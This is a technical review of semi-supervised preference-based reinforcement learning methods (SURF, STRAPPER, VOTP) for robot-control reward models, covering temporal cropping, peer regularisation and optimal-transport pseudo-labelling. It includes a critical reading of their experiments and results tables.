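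### Cropping two clips

SURF crops two recordings of 60 steps each into shorter clips. It picks one random length between 45 and 55 steps for both clips, then chooses each clip's starting point separately. The cropped pair keeps the original pair's label, whether that was the teacher's answer or a pseudo-label.

Both clips need the same length because the reward model compares their summed rewards. If every step scored 0.5, a 55-step clip would total 27.5 and a 45-step clip 22.5. The gap of 5 would make the model more than 99% confident that the longer clip was better, even though the behaviour in both was equally good.

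A recording of 60 steps has 16 possible starting points for a 45-step crop, 15 for a 46-step crop, and so on down to six for a 55-step crop. The two starting points are independent, so the number of distinct crop pairs from one labelled pair is

$$16^2 + 15^2 + \dots + 6^2 = 1441$$

One hundred comparisons would therefore yield 144,100 training pairs. These are far less useful than 144,100 separate answers, or even 1,000, because crops of the same recording are nearly the same, with any two sharing at least 30 steps. The 1,441 pairs from each comparison also repeat a single choice by the teacher, so if that choice is wrong, every pair is mislabeled.

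The teacher judges only 50 of the 60 steps in each recording. Park and colleagues' settings list a segment length of 50 for comparisons and 60 before cropping. According to *PbRL*, the teacher compares two 50-step segments, and the program stores each one with five extra steps on either side. A crop can therefore include steps the teacher didn't see. If the recording's steps are numbered 1 to 60, the teacher judged steps 6 to 55, so a 45-step crop that starts at step 1 contains five unjudged steps and leaves out the last ten judged ones. Every crop keeps at least 40 of the 50 judged steps and includes at most five unjudged ones.

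Unlike the image shifts in RAD and DrQ, cropping leaves each step's input unchanged. The reward model scores each step separately and adds up the scores, so a crop only changes which steps count towards the sum. Suppose the model fits a preference by giving a very high score to one step near the end of the preferred segment. Some crops leave that step out, which removes the gap between the two segments' sums and raises the loss. Training therefore pushes the model to fit the preference using steps that most crops contain. But steps 16 to 45 appear in every crop, so cropping can't help identify which of those 30 steps mattered.

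Park and colleagues justify the procedure by assuming that a person's preference would stay the same after a slight shift or change of length. This assumption can fail. Suppose a robot earns nothing for most of one segment, then reaches its goal and earns 1 on each of the last ten judged steps, for a total of 10. In the other segment it earns a steady 0.18 per step, for a total of 9, so the teacher prefers the first. If the program keeps only steps 1 to 45 of both recordings, it cuts those ten steps. The first clip is then worth 0 and the second 8.1, but the label still marks the first as preferred.

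According to *PbRL*, a reviewer called the assumption too strong, and the reply cited the success of cropping in computer vision. The analogy is weak because a cropped clip may leave out the event that decided the comparison, whereas a cropped photograph of a cat usually still shows a cat. Kang and colleagues later designed STRAPPER in response to this objection. Cropping also requires segments of a standard length. *ICPL* (2024) included SURF in its experiments but used only the pseudo-labels, because its trajectories varied in length and the length itself might affect a trajectory's quality.

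### Results on nine tasks

All the labels in the SURF experiments came from a scripted teacher. Park and colleagues chose a script because human teachers make it hard to evaluate algorithms quickly and quantitatively. In the commands they published for two of the tasks, the settings for the teacher's mistakes, skipped pairs and ties are all zero. The experiments therefore show what a reward model can learn from a small number of correct answers, but not what happens when pseudo-labels build on human mistakes.

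Six of the tasks came from Meta-world, a set of simulated robot-arm manipulation tasks: Hammer, Door Open, Button Press, Sweep Into, Drawer Open and Window Open. Park and colleagues trained SURF and PEBBLE five times each on every task, with equal label budgets. SURF had the higher success rate on all six, and on four it matched SAC trained on the true reward. In the most striking case, with a few hundred comparisons, SURF succeeded nearly 100% of the time and PEBBLE about 50%. This was apparently Window Open, which had a budget of 400 comparisons.

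Other Meta-world tasks had much larger budgets, up to 10,000 comparisons for Hammer. At the three to five seconds per comparison that Christiano and colleagues measured, a person would need 20 to 33 minutes for 400 comparisons and 8 to 14 hours for 10,000. So SURF reduced the labels needed for some tasks to a number one person could supply in a sitting, but not for Hammer.

The other three tasks were Walker-walk, Cheetah-run and Quadruped-walk from the DeepMind Control Suite, with budgets of 100 or 1,000 comparisons. SURF did better than PEBBLE on all three. Park and colleagues describe either budget as a few minutes of human work. That is about right for 100, but 1,000 would take roughly an hour.

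The experiments with images used DrQ-v2 instead of SAC in both methods. SURF again beat PEBBLE on the three locomotion tasks, and on Walker-walk it matched DrQ-v2 trained on the true reward with 200 comparisons. These experiments also used milder settings than before. Each batch contained one unlabelled pair per labelled pair instead of four. On Walker-walk and Quadruped-walk, the pseudo-labels had a weight of 0.1 instead of 1, and the crops were 48 to 52 steps long, cut from 54-step recordings. That leaves 135 possible crop pairs per comparison instead of 1,441.

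DrQ-v2 shifts the images that the agent trains on. Park and colleagues suggest combining temporal cropping with image augmentation as future work, so this experiment doesn't show whether image shifts would help the reward model.

SURF's reward model may also have trained more than PEBBLE's, even though both methods had the same label budget. In the published commands, a setting named "reward_update" is 1,000 for SURF and 50 for PEBBLE on Walker-walk, and 20 for SURF and 10 for PEBBLE on Hammer. Judging by its name, it controls how much the reward model trains in each session. If the paper's own runs used these values, SURF's reward model may have had up to 20 times as much training on Walker-walk. The comparison of the two complete methods would still be valid, since extra training needs no labels, but it would be harder to attribute the improvement to pseudo-labels and cropping. It's unclear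 whether PEBBLE would have gained from the same setting, since many more passes over 100 uncropped comparisons might cause overfitting.

### Which parts of SURF help

Park and colleagues trained four versions on Walker-walk with 100 comparisons: plain PEBBLE, PEBBLE with pseudo-labels, PEBBLE with cropping, and PEBBLE with both. Pseudo-labels alone made the agent learn faster and reach a higher final score. Cropping alone also helped, and the combination did best. The results were similar on Window Open with 400 comparisons and on Hammer with 10,000. (*PbRL* notes that two reviewers had asked for ablations on more tasks.)

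This design separates the gains from augmentation and pseudo-labels, which Chen and colleagues' work on imitation learning showed to be necessary. Adding pseudo-labels improved the version that already used cropping. The Hammer result also suggests that the two techniques help beyond very small label budgets.

A separate test compared cropping with two alterations that Laskin and colleagues had used on joint positions. Random amplitude scaling multiplies the robot's state by a random number between 0.8 and 1.2, and Gaussian noise adds random values to it. Both use the same random values throughout a segment. On Walker-walk with 100 comparisons, scaling improved on plain PEBBLE but did less well than cropping, and noise made PEBBLE worse. A likely reason is that cropping uses only states the simulator produced, while the other two can create impossible ones. Park and colleagues suggest in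 the main text that scaling could improve SURF, but in their appendix, combining scaling or noise with cropping did no better than cropping alone.

They also varied four settings, again on Walker-walk with 100 comparisons. The first three tests used full SURF, and the last used PEBBLE with only cropping added.

| Setting | Values tried | Usual value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold $\tau$ | 0.95, 0.97, 0.99, 0.999 | 0.99 or 0.999 | Little difference, except that 0.95 was worse |
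| Unlabelled pairs per labelled pair in a batch | 1, 2, 4, 7 | 4 | Little difference, with a slight drop at 7 |
| Weight of the pseudo-labels $\lambda$ | 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2 | 1 | More to gain from tuning than with the other two |
| Crop length, in steps above or below 50 | 2, 5, 10, 20 | 5 | All better than no cropping, with 20 slightly worse than 10 |

FixMatch used a threshold of 0.95 to classify photographs into ten classes. Park and colleagues suggest that the best threshold is higher for comparisons because there are only two possible answers. With no information, a model gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1 but each side of a comparison 0.5, which is much closer to the threshold. Park and colleagues attribute the drop at a ratio of 7 to overfitting on the unlabelled pairs.

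The tolerance for longer and shorter crops is surprising, since a range of 20 allows clips from 30 to 70 steps long. But walking may be an unusually favourable case. It repeats the same movements, so most stretches of a good walk look alike and a crop seldom removes anything essential. In hammering a nail or opening a window, the end matters, and a crop could remove it. Cropping helped on both of those tasks, but Park and colleagues varied the crop length only on Walker-walk.

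Choosing these settings would be harder with a human teacher. Park and colleagues could measure each version against the true reward, which someone who needs a learned reward doesn't have. Trying several values would also require more labels, because each setting changes how the agent behaves and therefore which pairs the teacher needs to judge. The label budget of the final run doesn't include these extra labels.

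The ablations measure how well the agent performs, not how many pseudo-labels were correct. A scripted teacher could have checked each pseudo-label, which would have shown how often those with a confidence of 0.99 were correct and whether mistakes accumulated.

### The saving on Window Open

Park and colleagues report their largest reduction in comparisons on Window Open, where SURF with 400 comparisons matched SAC trained on the true reward. They write that PEBBLE needs 2,500, roughly six times as many, to do about as well. But the 2,500 figure comes from Lee and colleagues' original PEBBLE experiments, which differed from the SURF experiments in several ways.

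| | PEBBLE, from Lee and colleagues | SURF, from Park and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 2,500 | 400 |
| Steps in each segment | 10 | 50 |
| Steps shown to the teacher in total | 50,000 | 40,000 |
| Comparisons per session | 64 | 10 |
| Environment steps between sessions | 2,400 | 5,000 |
| How the program selected pairs | Predictions closest to 50:50 | Most disagreement |
| Training runs | 10 | 5 |

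The difference in segment length probably matters most. SURF's teacher answered 84% fewer questions but judged only 20% fewer steps, because its segments were longer. Longer segments can make each answer more informative. Lee and colleagues found that PEBBLE learned more from longer segments than from single steps on the four-legged robot. A human teacher would also take longer to watch longer segments, so the reduction in questions overstates the time saved.

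Segment length alone doesn't explain SURF's success, because Park and colleagues also ran PEBBLE with 400 comparisons of 50-step segments and it fell well short of SAC. But PEBBLE might have succeeded with 800 or 1,200 such comparisons, in which case SURF would have reduced the number needed by a factor of two or three.

SURF also spread its 400 comparisons over about 200,000 environment steps, while PEBBLE used all 2,500 of its comparisons in about 95,000. Christiano and colleagues had shown that a reward model needs some comparisons from later in training, so SURF's slower schedule may have made each comparison more useful. How the pairs were selected probably mattered less, since Lee and colleagues found little difference between selection methods on Window Open.

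Lee and colleagues also didn't look for the smallest sufficient budget. For Window Open and three similar tasks, they list budgets of 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 comparisons. The lowest they tried, 2,500, was enough for PEBBLE, but fewer might have been enough too.

A test on Walker-walk comes closer to measuring how many labels SURF saves. Park and colleagues ran SURF and PEBBLE with 50, 100, 200 and 400 comparisons, and SURF did better at every budget, most clearly at 50 and 100. However, they compare the methods only at equal budgets and don't work out the saving. If PEBBLE with 200 comparisons had done as well as SURF with 100, for example, SURF would have halved the labels needed for that level of performance. The same kind of test on Window Open would have needed only computing time, since a scripted teacher can answer another 2,100 comparisons.

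## When a small change reverses the preference (STRAPPER)

A temporal crop can cut out the event that decided a comparison. Kang and colleagues describe a more general problem, the similarity trap, in which two segments can be almost identical and still deserve opposite labels. This is most serious for consistency regularisation. Their method, STRAPPER, keeps that technique but adds a loss term to counteract the problem.

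### One fatal step

The STRAPPER paper gives the example of three drives by a self-driving car. One is smooth and safe. Another is just as smooth, but at one step the car fails to avoid a pedestrian. The third is crooked but safe. People prefer the smooth, safe drive to the crooked one, but they prefer the crooked one to the drive that hits the pedestrian, however good the rest of that drive was.

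In an illustrative example, the smooth drive has 50 steps worth 1 each, for a total of 50, and the crooked drive has 50 steps worth 0.5 each, for a total of 25. The smooth drive wins by 25 points. If a crash worth −100 replaces one of its steps, its total falls to −51 and it loses by 76 points, although the other 49 steps are the same. Consistency regularisation treats the two comparisons as near copies and pulls their predictions together. One prediction should be close to 1 and the other close to 0, so the model becomes less certain about both.

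The reward model may be unable to represent this preference with high confidence. STRAPPER builds on the code of PEBBLE and SURF, where each step's score lies between −1 and 1, so changing one step lowers a segment's total by at most 2. A model that scores the smooth drive 25 points above the crooked one must therefore score the fatal drive at least 23 points above it, and would give that comparison a confident but wrong pseudo-label. The model can get both comparisons right only if the two gaps total at most 2 points. If each gap is 1 point, the Bradley–Terry model assigns each correct preference a probability of only 73%. The model can do better only if the danger is visible in many steps, such as all those in which the car fails to brake.

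Cropping can produce wrong labels even when the teacher is right. Suppose a teacher watches two full 60-step recordings, and the smooth drive crashes at step 4. The smooth drive totals −41 and the crooked one 30, so the teacher prefers the crooked one. A 50-step crop of the smooth drive can start at any of 11 positions, and the 7 that start at step 5 or later leave out the crash. The smooth crop then totals 50 and the crooked one 25, but the crooked drive is still labeled as better. In SURF, the teacher sees only steps 6 to 55, and so would miss this crash and prefer the smooth drive. The label would then be wrong for the other 4 positions, where the crop includes the crash.

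Kang and colleagues describe another difficulty when the two near-identical drives are compared with each other. A half-trained reward model fails to detect the fatal step and gives a pseudo-label of 50:50. The next model, trained on that label, learns that the step doesn't matter. However, they also list a confidence threshold in their settings, which would discard a 50:50 pseudo-label before training.

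### How many reversals consistency can tolerate

The formal argument relies on work on image classification by Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020). Their paper, *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, examines why a model trained on pseudo-labels can become more accurate than the model that produced them. It assumes expansion and separation. Expansion means that each class is well connected, so that any small set of its examples has a neighbourhood at least $c$ times as large. Separation means that neighbouring examples rarely belong to different classes. Under these assumptions, most neighbours of a wrongly labelled example have correct labels, so consistency regularisation can correct the wrong label.

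Let $\mu$ be the largest share of examples for which some permitted alteration changes the true class. Wei and colleagues prove that the new model's error satisfies

$$\text{Err}(\hat G) \le \frac{2}{c-1}\,\text{Err}(G_{\text{pl}}) + \frac{2c}{c-1}\,\mu$$

where $\text{Err}(G_{\text{pl}})$ is the error rate of the pseudo-labels and $c$ must be greater than 3. Take $c = 5$ and pseudo-labels that are wrong 10% of the time. If no alteration ever changes the class, the bound is 5%. If $\mu$ is 1%, it rises to 7.5%, and at 2% it reaches 10%, so the theory no longer promises any improvement.

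Kang and colleagues argue that the similarity trap rules out the separation assumption. They add that a segment has far fewer dimensions than an image, so a small change to a segment is more likely to affect how good it is. But separation allows some reversals, and the guarantee weakens gradually as they become more common, so a few fatal steps wouldn't be enough to make consistency regularisation fail. Even if reversals were common, a bound of this kind could show only that success isn't guaranteed, not that the method will fail.

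Reversals also occur without any fatal step. If two segments have total rewards of 25.0 and 25.1, almost any alteration can change which is better. Near ties like this are common in walking tasks, so separation should fail there too. These reversals do less harm, because it hardly matters which of two almost equally good segments the reward model prefers, but the bound counts every wrong label equally.

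### Four semi-supervised methods added to PEBBLE

Kang and colleagues first tested whether consistency regularisation really causes trouble. They added four semi-supervised methods to PEBBLE, one at a time.

| Method | What it does with pairs that nobody has judged |
|---|---|
| Pseudo-labelling | Trains on the reward model's confident predictions, as SURF does |
| Plain consistency | Penalises the squared difference between predictions for two altered copies, without pseudo-labels |
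| FixMatch | Makes a pseudo-label from a lightly altered copy and trains on a heavily altered one |
| Noisy Student | Trains a new model on an earlier model's pseudo-labels, adding noise only to the new model's training |

STRAPPER reports three runs of each method on every task. Two tasks were simulated walking robots, Walker-walk and Quadruped-walk, with budgets of 100 and 1,000 comparisons. The other two were robot-arm tasks from Meta-world, Window Open and Button Press, with budgets of 400 and 2,000. A scripted teacher provided all the preference labels.

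All four methods improved on PEBBLE in the walking tasks, and the three that use consistency matched or beat plain pseudo-labelling. But those three did poorly in the robot-arm tasks. Kang and colleagues conclude that the similarity trap is more common there, because the arm has to handle objects precisely and a slight difference can be a serious mistake.

The pattern fits their explanation, but the two kinds of task also differ in other ways. The walking experiments used a reward model with two layers of 1,024 units, and the robot-arm experiments used one with three layers of 256. The teacher gave feedback every 20,000 or 30,000 steps for walking, but every 5,000 for the arm. Each method also had only three runs, so one unlucky run can shift its average considerably.

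The three consistency methods altered the robot's state only slightly, multiplying it by a random number between 0.995 and 1.005. That range is one-fortieth as wide as the one Park and colleagues used to test SURF. A robot arm's state includes the positions of the gripper and the object. If both are multiplied by the same number, the distance between them changes by at most 0.5%, so a gap of 10 millimetres might become 10.05. Such a small change seems unlikely to turn a good grasp into a bad one often. Consistency regularisation may have harmed performance on the robot-arm tasks in some other way, for example by making the reward model less sensitive to small movements in general.

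### Subtracting the loss on a mismatched label

STRAPPER's remedy is peer regularisation. Let $L^{\text{CR}}$ be the loss on the teacher's comparisons and the pseudo-labelled pairs together. For the added term, the program draws a segment pair $n_1$ at random and, independently, the label $\tilde y_{n_2}$ of another pair. It then subtracts the loss for predicting that unrelated label:

$$L^{\text{peer}} = L^{\text{CR}} - \mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(P(\sigma^i_{n_1}, \sigma^j_{n_1}),\; \tilde y_{n_2}\big)\Big]$$

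Here $\ell$ is the cross-entropy and $P$ is the Bradley–Terry prediction. A label from another pair carries no information about this one, so the term penalises the model when its predictions match such labels.

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning with Instance-Dependent Label Noise*, show that the subtracted term is equal, on average, to a loss measured against the overall frequency of each label. For comparisons, it is arbitrary which segment comes first, so each answer should make up about half the labels. This makes the effect easy to calculate. For a pair with label $y$ (1 if the first segment is better) and a gap $d$ between the summed rewards, the average loss is

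$$-y\ln P - (1-y)\ln(1-P) + \tfrac12 \ln P + \tfrac12 \ln(1-P) = -\big(y - \tfrac12\big)\, d$$

With peer regularisation, the loss falls linearly as the gap widens, and for $y = 1$ its gradient with respect to the gap always has size 0.5. Under ordinary cross-entropy, the gradient shrinks from 0.27 at a gap of 1 to 0.01 at a gap of 4.6, so training almost stops once the model is confident. Peer regularisation keeps widening the gap until the reward model's scores reach their limits.

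With a pseudo-label of 0.6, ordinary cross-entropy is lowest when the model also predicts 0.6, whereas the peer term pushes the prediction past 0.6 towards 1. If the pseudo-label is exactly 0.5, the average loss is zero at every gap, so peer regularisation doesn't push the model towards either segment. It therefore can't resolve a comparison in which the model has completely failed to detect the fatal step.

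Cheng and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Under conditions that include a network of unlimited capacity, a prediction that gives every answer some probability is never a local optimum. Kang and colleagues use the theorem to argue that the peer term restores the confidence that consistency regularisation takes away, and that pseudo-labels will then be closer to the true ones. But greater confidence doesn't imply more accurate pseudo-labels. If the model leans 60:40 towards the fatal drive, the peer term makes it certain of the wrong answer, and the next model trains on that answer.

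### What peer loss guarantees about wrong labels

Peer regularisation comes from research on incorrect labels. Liu and Guo (2019), in *Peer Loss Functions*, wanted to train a classifier on labels that are sometimes wrong without estimating how often. Let $e_+$ and $e_-$ be the error rates for the two classes. They prove that the expected peer loss on the faulty labels is $1 - e_+ - e_-$ times the expected peer loss on the correct ones. If 20% of the labels in each class are wrong, the factor is 0.6. Multiplying a loss by a positive constant doesn't change which classifier minimises it, so when the two classes are equally common, the best classifier is the same as with perfect labels.

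The proof requires errors to be equally likely for every example in a class. Kang and colleagues write that this holds for STRAPPER because the errors come from the training process and so don't depend on the data. But the similarity trap means that errors are concentrated in comparisons between segments that look alike but differ in value. If the trap is real, the condition used to justify the remedy doesn't hold.

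Zhu, Liu and Liu (2020), in *A Second-Order Approach to Learning with Instance-Dependent Label Noise*, calculate how much this matters. For equally common classes, they bound the share of wrong predictions by

$$\frac{2(\epsilon_+ + \epsilon_-)}{1 - e_+ - e_-}$$

where $\epsilon_+$ and $\epsilon_-$ limit how far the error rates for individual examples stray, on average, from the overall rates. Suppose 10% of the labels in each class are wrong. If every example is equally likely to be mislabelled, the bound is zero. If half the examples are never mislabelled and the other half are mislabelled 20% of the time, it is 50%, no better than guessing.

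Zhu and colleagues also find that peer loss gives less weight to groups of examples whose labels are often wrong. The weight is again $1 - e_+ - e_-$, now calculated from each group's own error rates. It is 0.8 for a group with error rates of 10% and 0.2 for one with error rates of 40%. When the error rates are above 50%, the weight is negative and training pushes the model towards the wrong answer. If the reward model fails to detect a fatal step, its pseudo-labels for the affected comparisons could easily be wrong more than half the time.

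This is a worst case, and peer loss often works well outside its assumptions. Zhu and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 photographs with artificial label errors that depended on the image. With 40% of the labels wrong, ordinary cross-entropy reached 76.2% accuracy and peer loss reached 83.3%. With 60% wrong, they reached 59.8% and 74.5%. STRAPPER could therefore benefit from the peer term even though the original proof doesn't apply to it.

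### Robot arms improve and walking robots get worse

Kang and colleagues compared STRAPPER with PEBBLE and SURF on four robot-arm tasks: Window Open, Button Press, Drawer Open and Door Open. STRAPPER did better than both or about as well, again with three runs per task. STRAPPER and SURF both used temporal cropping, so cropping alone doesn't explain the improvement. (STRAPPER thus retains an alteration that can itself remove a fatal step.)

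Adding the peer term lowered performance on the walking tasks. Kang and colleagues suggest that small differences rarely cause failure in walking, so there is little for the term to correct, and that the term also makes the agent explore less. Some later evidence also suggests that details matter less in such tasks. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) found that its methods were fairly insensitive to segment length in locomotion, possibly because the movements repeat, so even a short segment shows what matters.

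The derivation above suggests a simpler reason. Many pairs of walking segments are nearly equal in value, and the peer term pushes the reward model to predict slight preferences with near certainty. This would hurt performance on the walking tasks whether or not the similarity trap exists.

The experiments show that consistency regularisation did badly on some tasks and that a method with a peer term did well on similar ones, but they don't show why. A term that raises confidence could help in the robot-arm tasks in several ways, such as by better separating the rewards for success and failure. Nobody measured how often a small change reversed a preference, so there is no evidence that it happened more in the tasks where consistency regularisation did badly.

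It is also doubtful that the tasks contained reversals like the one in the driving example. The scripted teacher preferred the segment with the larger total reward. In the DeepMind Control Suite, which supplied the walking tasks, each step earns between 0 and 1, so changing one step changes a segment's total by at most 1. In the robot-arm tasks, the agent can lose the reward for many later steps after one slip, but then the two segments differ in all those steps and are no longer nearly identical. A human teacher who rejects a whole segment because of one moment would produce many more reversals than this script. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether people judge segments the way the script does.

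The scripted teacher would have made the measurement easy. A program could search the replay buffer for pairs of comparisons with nearly identical segments, label each comparison with the script, and count how often the labels in a pair differ. If that rate were much higher for Window Open than for Walker-walk, the explanation would be far stronger. A more direct test would add a rare, heavy penalty to a walking task and check whether consistency regularisation then fails.

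### Teachers that make mistakes

Kang and colleagues also tested STRAPPER on one task, Walker-walk, with scripted teachers that gave imperfect answers, for example by flipping some preferences at random or choosing less reliably between segments of similar value. PEBBLE's performance fell sharply as the errors increased, and it remained unstable with plain consistency, pseudo-labelling or Noisy Student added. STRAPPER was more robust to the errors than all of these methods.

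Peer loss should help when labels are flipped at random, which is the kind of error Liu and Guo designed it for. The theory fits less well when mistakes are concentrated in comparisons between segments of similar value. The results don't show which kind of mistake STRAPPER handled well.

These results are also hard to reconcile with the earlier experiment, in which the peer term lowered performance on walking tasks when the teacher made no mistakes. Here, Kang and colleagues report that STRAPPER consistently beat the other semi-supervised methods on one of those tasks. Both findings could be true if the peer term hurts performance when the teacher's answers are perfect but helps as errors increase, which would matter for work with human teachers. But one task is weak evidence for this, and the robot-arm tasks, where STRAPPER was supposed to be most useful, were tested only with perfect teachers.

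In another test on Walker-walk, Kang and colleagues varied both the number of comparisons and the error rate. Fewer comparisons hurt PEBBLE more than less accurate ones did. STRAPPER lost less performance when comparisons were scarce, even with many errors. Kang and colleagues don't work out how many comparisons PEBBLE would need to match STRAPPER, just as Park and colleagues don't for SURF.

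## Pseudo-labels from ten comparisons (VOTP)

SURF and STRAPPER take their pseudo-labels from the reward model they are training, so the pseudo-labels can only be as good as that model. Park and colleagues tested SURF only with 50 or more comparisons. Ten comparisons constrain the reward model very little. A network with two layers of 256 units has more than 65,000 weights, so it can fit all ten labels in many ways that predict different preferences for other pairs.

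*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents VOTP, a method that gets the pseudo-labels from a different model, a video network already trained on recordings of people. If two unlabelled clips resemble two clips that the teacher has compared, VOTP gives them the same preference. The reward model then trains on both the teacher's labels and the pseudo-labels.

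VOTP works offline, so the agent learns from a fixed dataset of recorded behaviour and cannot act in its environment during training. The teacher compares segments from that dataset, and the reward model learns from the comparisons. The reward model then assigns a reward to every recorded step, and an offline algorithm called IQL trains the policy on the data with these rewards. Because the dataset is fixed, a bad reward model can't affect which behaviour the teacher sees next, as it can in PEBBLE or SURF, but the teacher also can't correct the agent later.

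### From similar clips to a preference

VOTP first renders every segment as a short video. S3D, a network trained on videos of everyday human activities, turns each one into a vector (a list of numbers). Videos that show similar movements should get vectors that are close together. Ten comparisons provide 20 labelled videos, and VOTP measures the distance from each of their vectors to the vector of each unlabelled video.

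It then matches the clips by optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to move material from one set of places to another when the cost depends on distance. Each of the $N$ labelled clips holds an equal share of the material, and each of the $M$ unlabelled clips must receive an equal share. Let $\mu_{ik}$ be the amount that goes from labelled clip $i$ to unlabelled clip $k$, and $c_{ik}$ the distance between them. The transport plan minimises

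$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{M} c_{ik}\,\mu_{ik}$$

so most of the material goes to clips that look similar. *Zero-shot Cross-task Preference Alignment for Offline RL via Optimal Transport* describes a related use of the technique, in which the plan carries preferences from one task to another. VOTP carries them between clips of the same task.

The teacher's answers go into a table $R$. The entry $R_{ij}$ is −1 if the teacher preferred clip $i$ to clip $j$, 1 if the teacher preferred $j$, and 0 if there was a tie or no comparison. For two unlabelled clips $k$ and $l$, the preference score is

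$$S_{kl} = \sum_{i,j} R_{ij}\,\big(\mu_{ik}\,\mu_{jl} - \mu_{il}\,\mu_{jk}\big)$$

The first product is large if $i$ resembles $k$ and $j$ resembles $l$, and the second is large if $i$ resembles $l$ and $j$ resembles $k$. VOTP divides $S$ by its largest possible absolute value, which is the number of non-zero entries in $R$ divided by $N^2$, so that the result lies between −1 and 1.

Suppose there is one labelled pair, the teacher preferred its first clip, and the transport plan is as follows.

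| | First unlabelled clip | Second unlabelled clip |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled clip 1 (preferred) | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Labelled clip 2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The score is

$$S = -(0.4 \times 0.4 - 0.1 \times 0.1) + (0.1 \times 0.1 - 0.4 \times 0.4) = -0.30$$

$R$ has two non-zero entries and $N^2$ is 4, so the largest possible absolute value is 0.5 and the normalised score is −0.6. A negative score means that the first unlabelled clip is preferred. VOTP discards the pair if the absolute value of the score is below a threshold $\tau_P$.

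Luu and colleagues set $M = 2$, so VOTP labels one pair at a time and the formula simplifies. Let $p$ be the fraction of the preferred clips' material that goes to the first unlabelled clip. If there are no ties and each labelled clip appears in only one comparison, the normalised score is $1 - 2p$. In the example, $p = 0.4/0.5 = 0.8$, which again gives −0.6.

So with one pair at a time, it makes no difference which labelled clips the teacher compared with each other. VOTP sorts them into winners and losers, so a clip that narrowly beat a terrible one counts as much as an excellent winner. The matching is also relative. If both unlabelled clips show a robot falling over, both may look more like the losers, but each must still receive half the material, and the one that looks slightly more like the winners receives more of the winners' material.

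Exact optimal transport is slow to compute, so VOTP uses Sinkhorn's algorithm, which adds a term that spreads the material more evenly. In a two-by-two case, the exact solution sends all of a clip's material to one place, so the score would be 1 or −1 however small the difference in distance. The amount of smoothing therefore helps determine how large the scores are and what threshold is right.

### Results with ten labels

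Luu and colleagues compared the methods on eight datasets. Four came from D4RL, a standard collection for offline learning, and cover a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker. The "medium-replay" datasets contain the experience of a partly trained agent, and the "medium-expert" ones mix its demonstrations with an expert's in equal parts. The other four datasets cover robot-arm tasks from Meta-World. Every method used ten comparisons, and VOTP also used 10,000 unlabelled pairs for locomotion and 50,000 for manipulation.

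The table gives normalised scores for locomotion and percentages of successful attempts for manipulation, averaged over five runs. "Labels only" is IQL with a reward model trained on the ten comparisons. "Zero reward" is IQL with every reward set to zero.

| Dataset | Zero reward | Labels only | SURF | LiRE | Flow-to-Better | VOTP | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-replay | 28.0 | 36.5 | 9.3 | 52.1 | 90.5 | 91.1 | 87.5 |
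| Hopper, medium-expert | 53.6 | 89.1 | 65.5 | 106.3 | 111.9 | 105.7 | 104.5 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 19.4 | 32.4 | 64.9 | 71.3 | 62.8 | 66.3 | 72.6 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 100.7 | 103.4 | 103.2 | 109.7 | 76.5 | 108.1 | 109.9 |
| **Locomotion average** | 50.4 | 65.3 | 59.5 | 83.2 | 85.4 | 92.8 | 93.6 |
| Door Open | 59.6 | 36.8 | 74.4 | 84.0 | 43.2 | 84.0 | 79.2 |
| Drawer Open | 61.0 | 36.0 | 57.6 | 70.0 | 52.8 | 71.2 | 83.2 |
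| Plate Slide | 38.4 | 15.2 | 23.2 | 38.0 | 41.6 | 57.6 | 56.0 |
| Sweep Into | 46.6 | 36.0 | 40.8 | 64.0 | 56.8 | 57.6 | 65.6 |
| **Manipulation average** | 51.4 | 31.0 | 51.0 | 64.0 | 48.6 | 67.6 | 71.0 |

The averages are the paper's, except in the zero-reward column, where they are means of the four rows. A few of the paper's averages don't match its rows. SURF's rows actually average 60.7 and 49.0, and LiRE's locomotion rows average 84.9. Correcting these averages doesn't change the order of the methods.

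In an appendix, Luu and colleagues report the zero-reward results, which change how the table should be read. An offline algorithm stays close to the recorded actions, so without a useful reward it more or less copies the data, some of which is good. On the walker's medium-expert dataset, copying already scores 100.7, which leaves little room for any reward model to improve the result. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) had warned about this problem with D4RL in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* and built new datasets to avoid it.

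On the manipulation tasks, training on ten labels alone averaged 31.0, worse than the 51.4 from training with zero reward. SURF scored 20 points higher than labels alone, which only brought it up to the zero-reward level. VOTP and LiRE were clearly above that level, and VOTP closed about four-fifths of the gap between zero reward and the true reward.

Luu and colleagues also trained a reward model using the scripted teacher's answers for all the pairs that VOTP pseudo-labeled. It averaged 92.4 on locomotion, almost the same as VOTP. On manipulation, the paper reports an average of 80.1, but the individual rows average 73.1. If the rows are right, perfect labels would have improved on VOTP by only five or six points there.

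### SURF's collapse on the hopper

Adding pseudo-labels with SURF's method lowered the score on the hopper's medium-replay dataset from 36.5 to 9.3, and lowered it by more than 20 points on the other hopper dataset. But the method doubled the labels-only score on the walker's medium-replay dataset and improved on labels alone in all four manipulation tasks.

Luu and colleagues think the drops in score came from confirmation bias and from inaccurate pseudo-labels, which a reward model trained on so few labels would tend to produce. This is plausible, but they measured the accuracy of VOTP's pseudo-labels and not SURF's. On the hopper's medium-replay dataset, agents trained with random rewards scored 48.2 and agents trained with reversed rewards scored 0.6, so SURF's learned reward was probably pushing the agent towards bad behaviour. That is consistent with confirmation bias, but it doesn't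 explain why the same procedure worked so well on the walker.

Segment length and the source of the labels may also have contributed. Segments in the locomotion datasets are 100 steps long. If SURF scored them whole, an average difference of 0.046 per step would be enough to reach a confidence of 0.99, half the difference needed with Park and colleagues' 50-step segments. The hopper's medium-replay dataset was the only one in the main comparison with labels from people. Luu and colleagues write that they used human labels because scripted ones didn't work for the baselines, even in large numbers.

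### LiRE and Flow-to-Better

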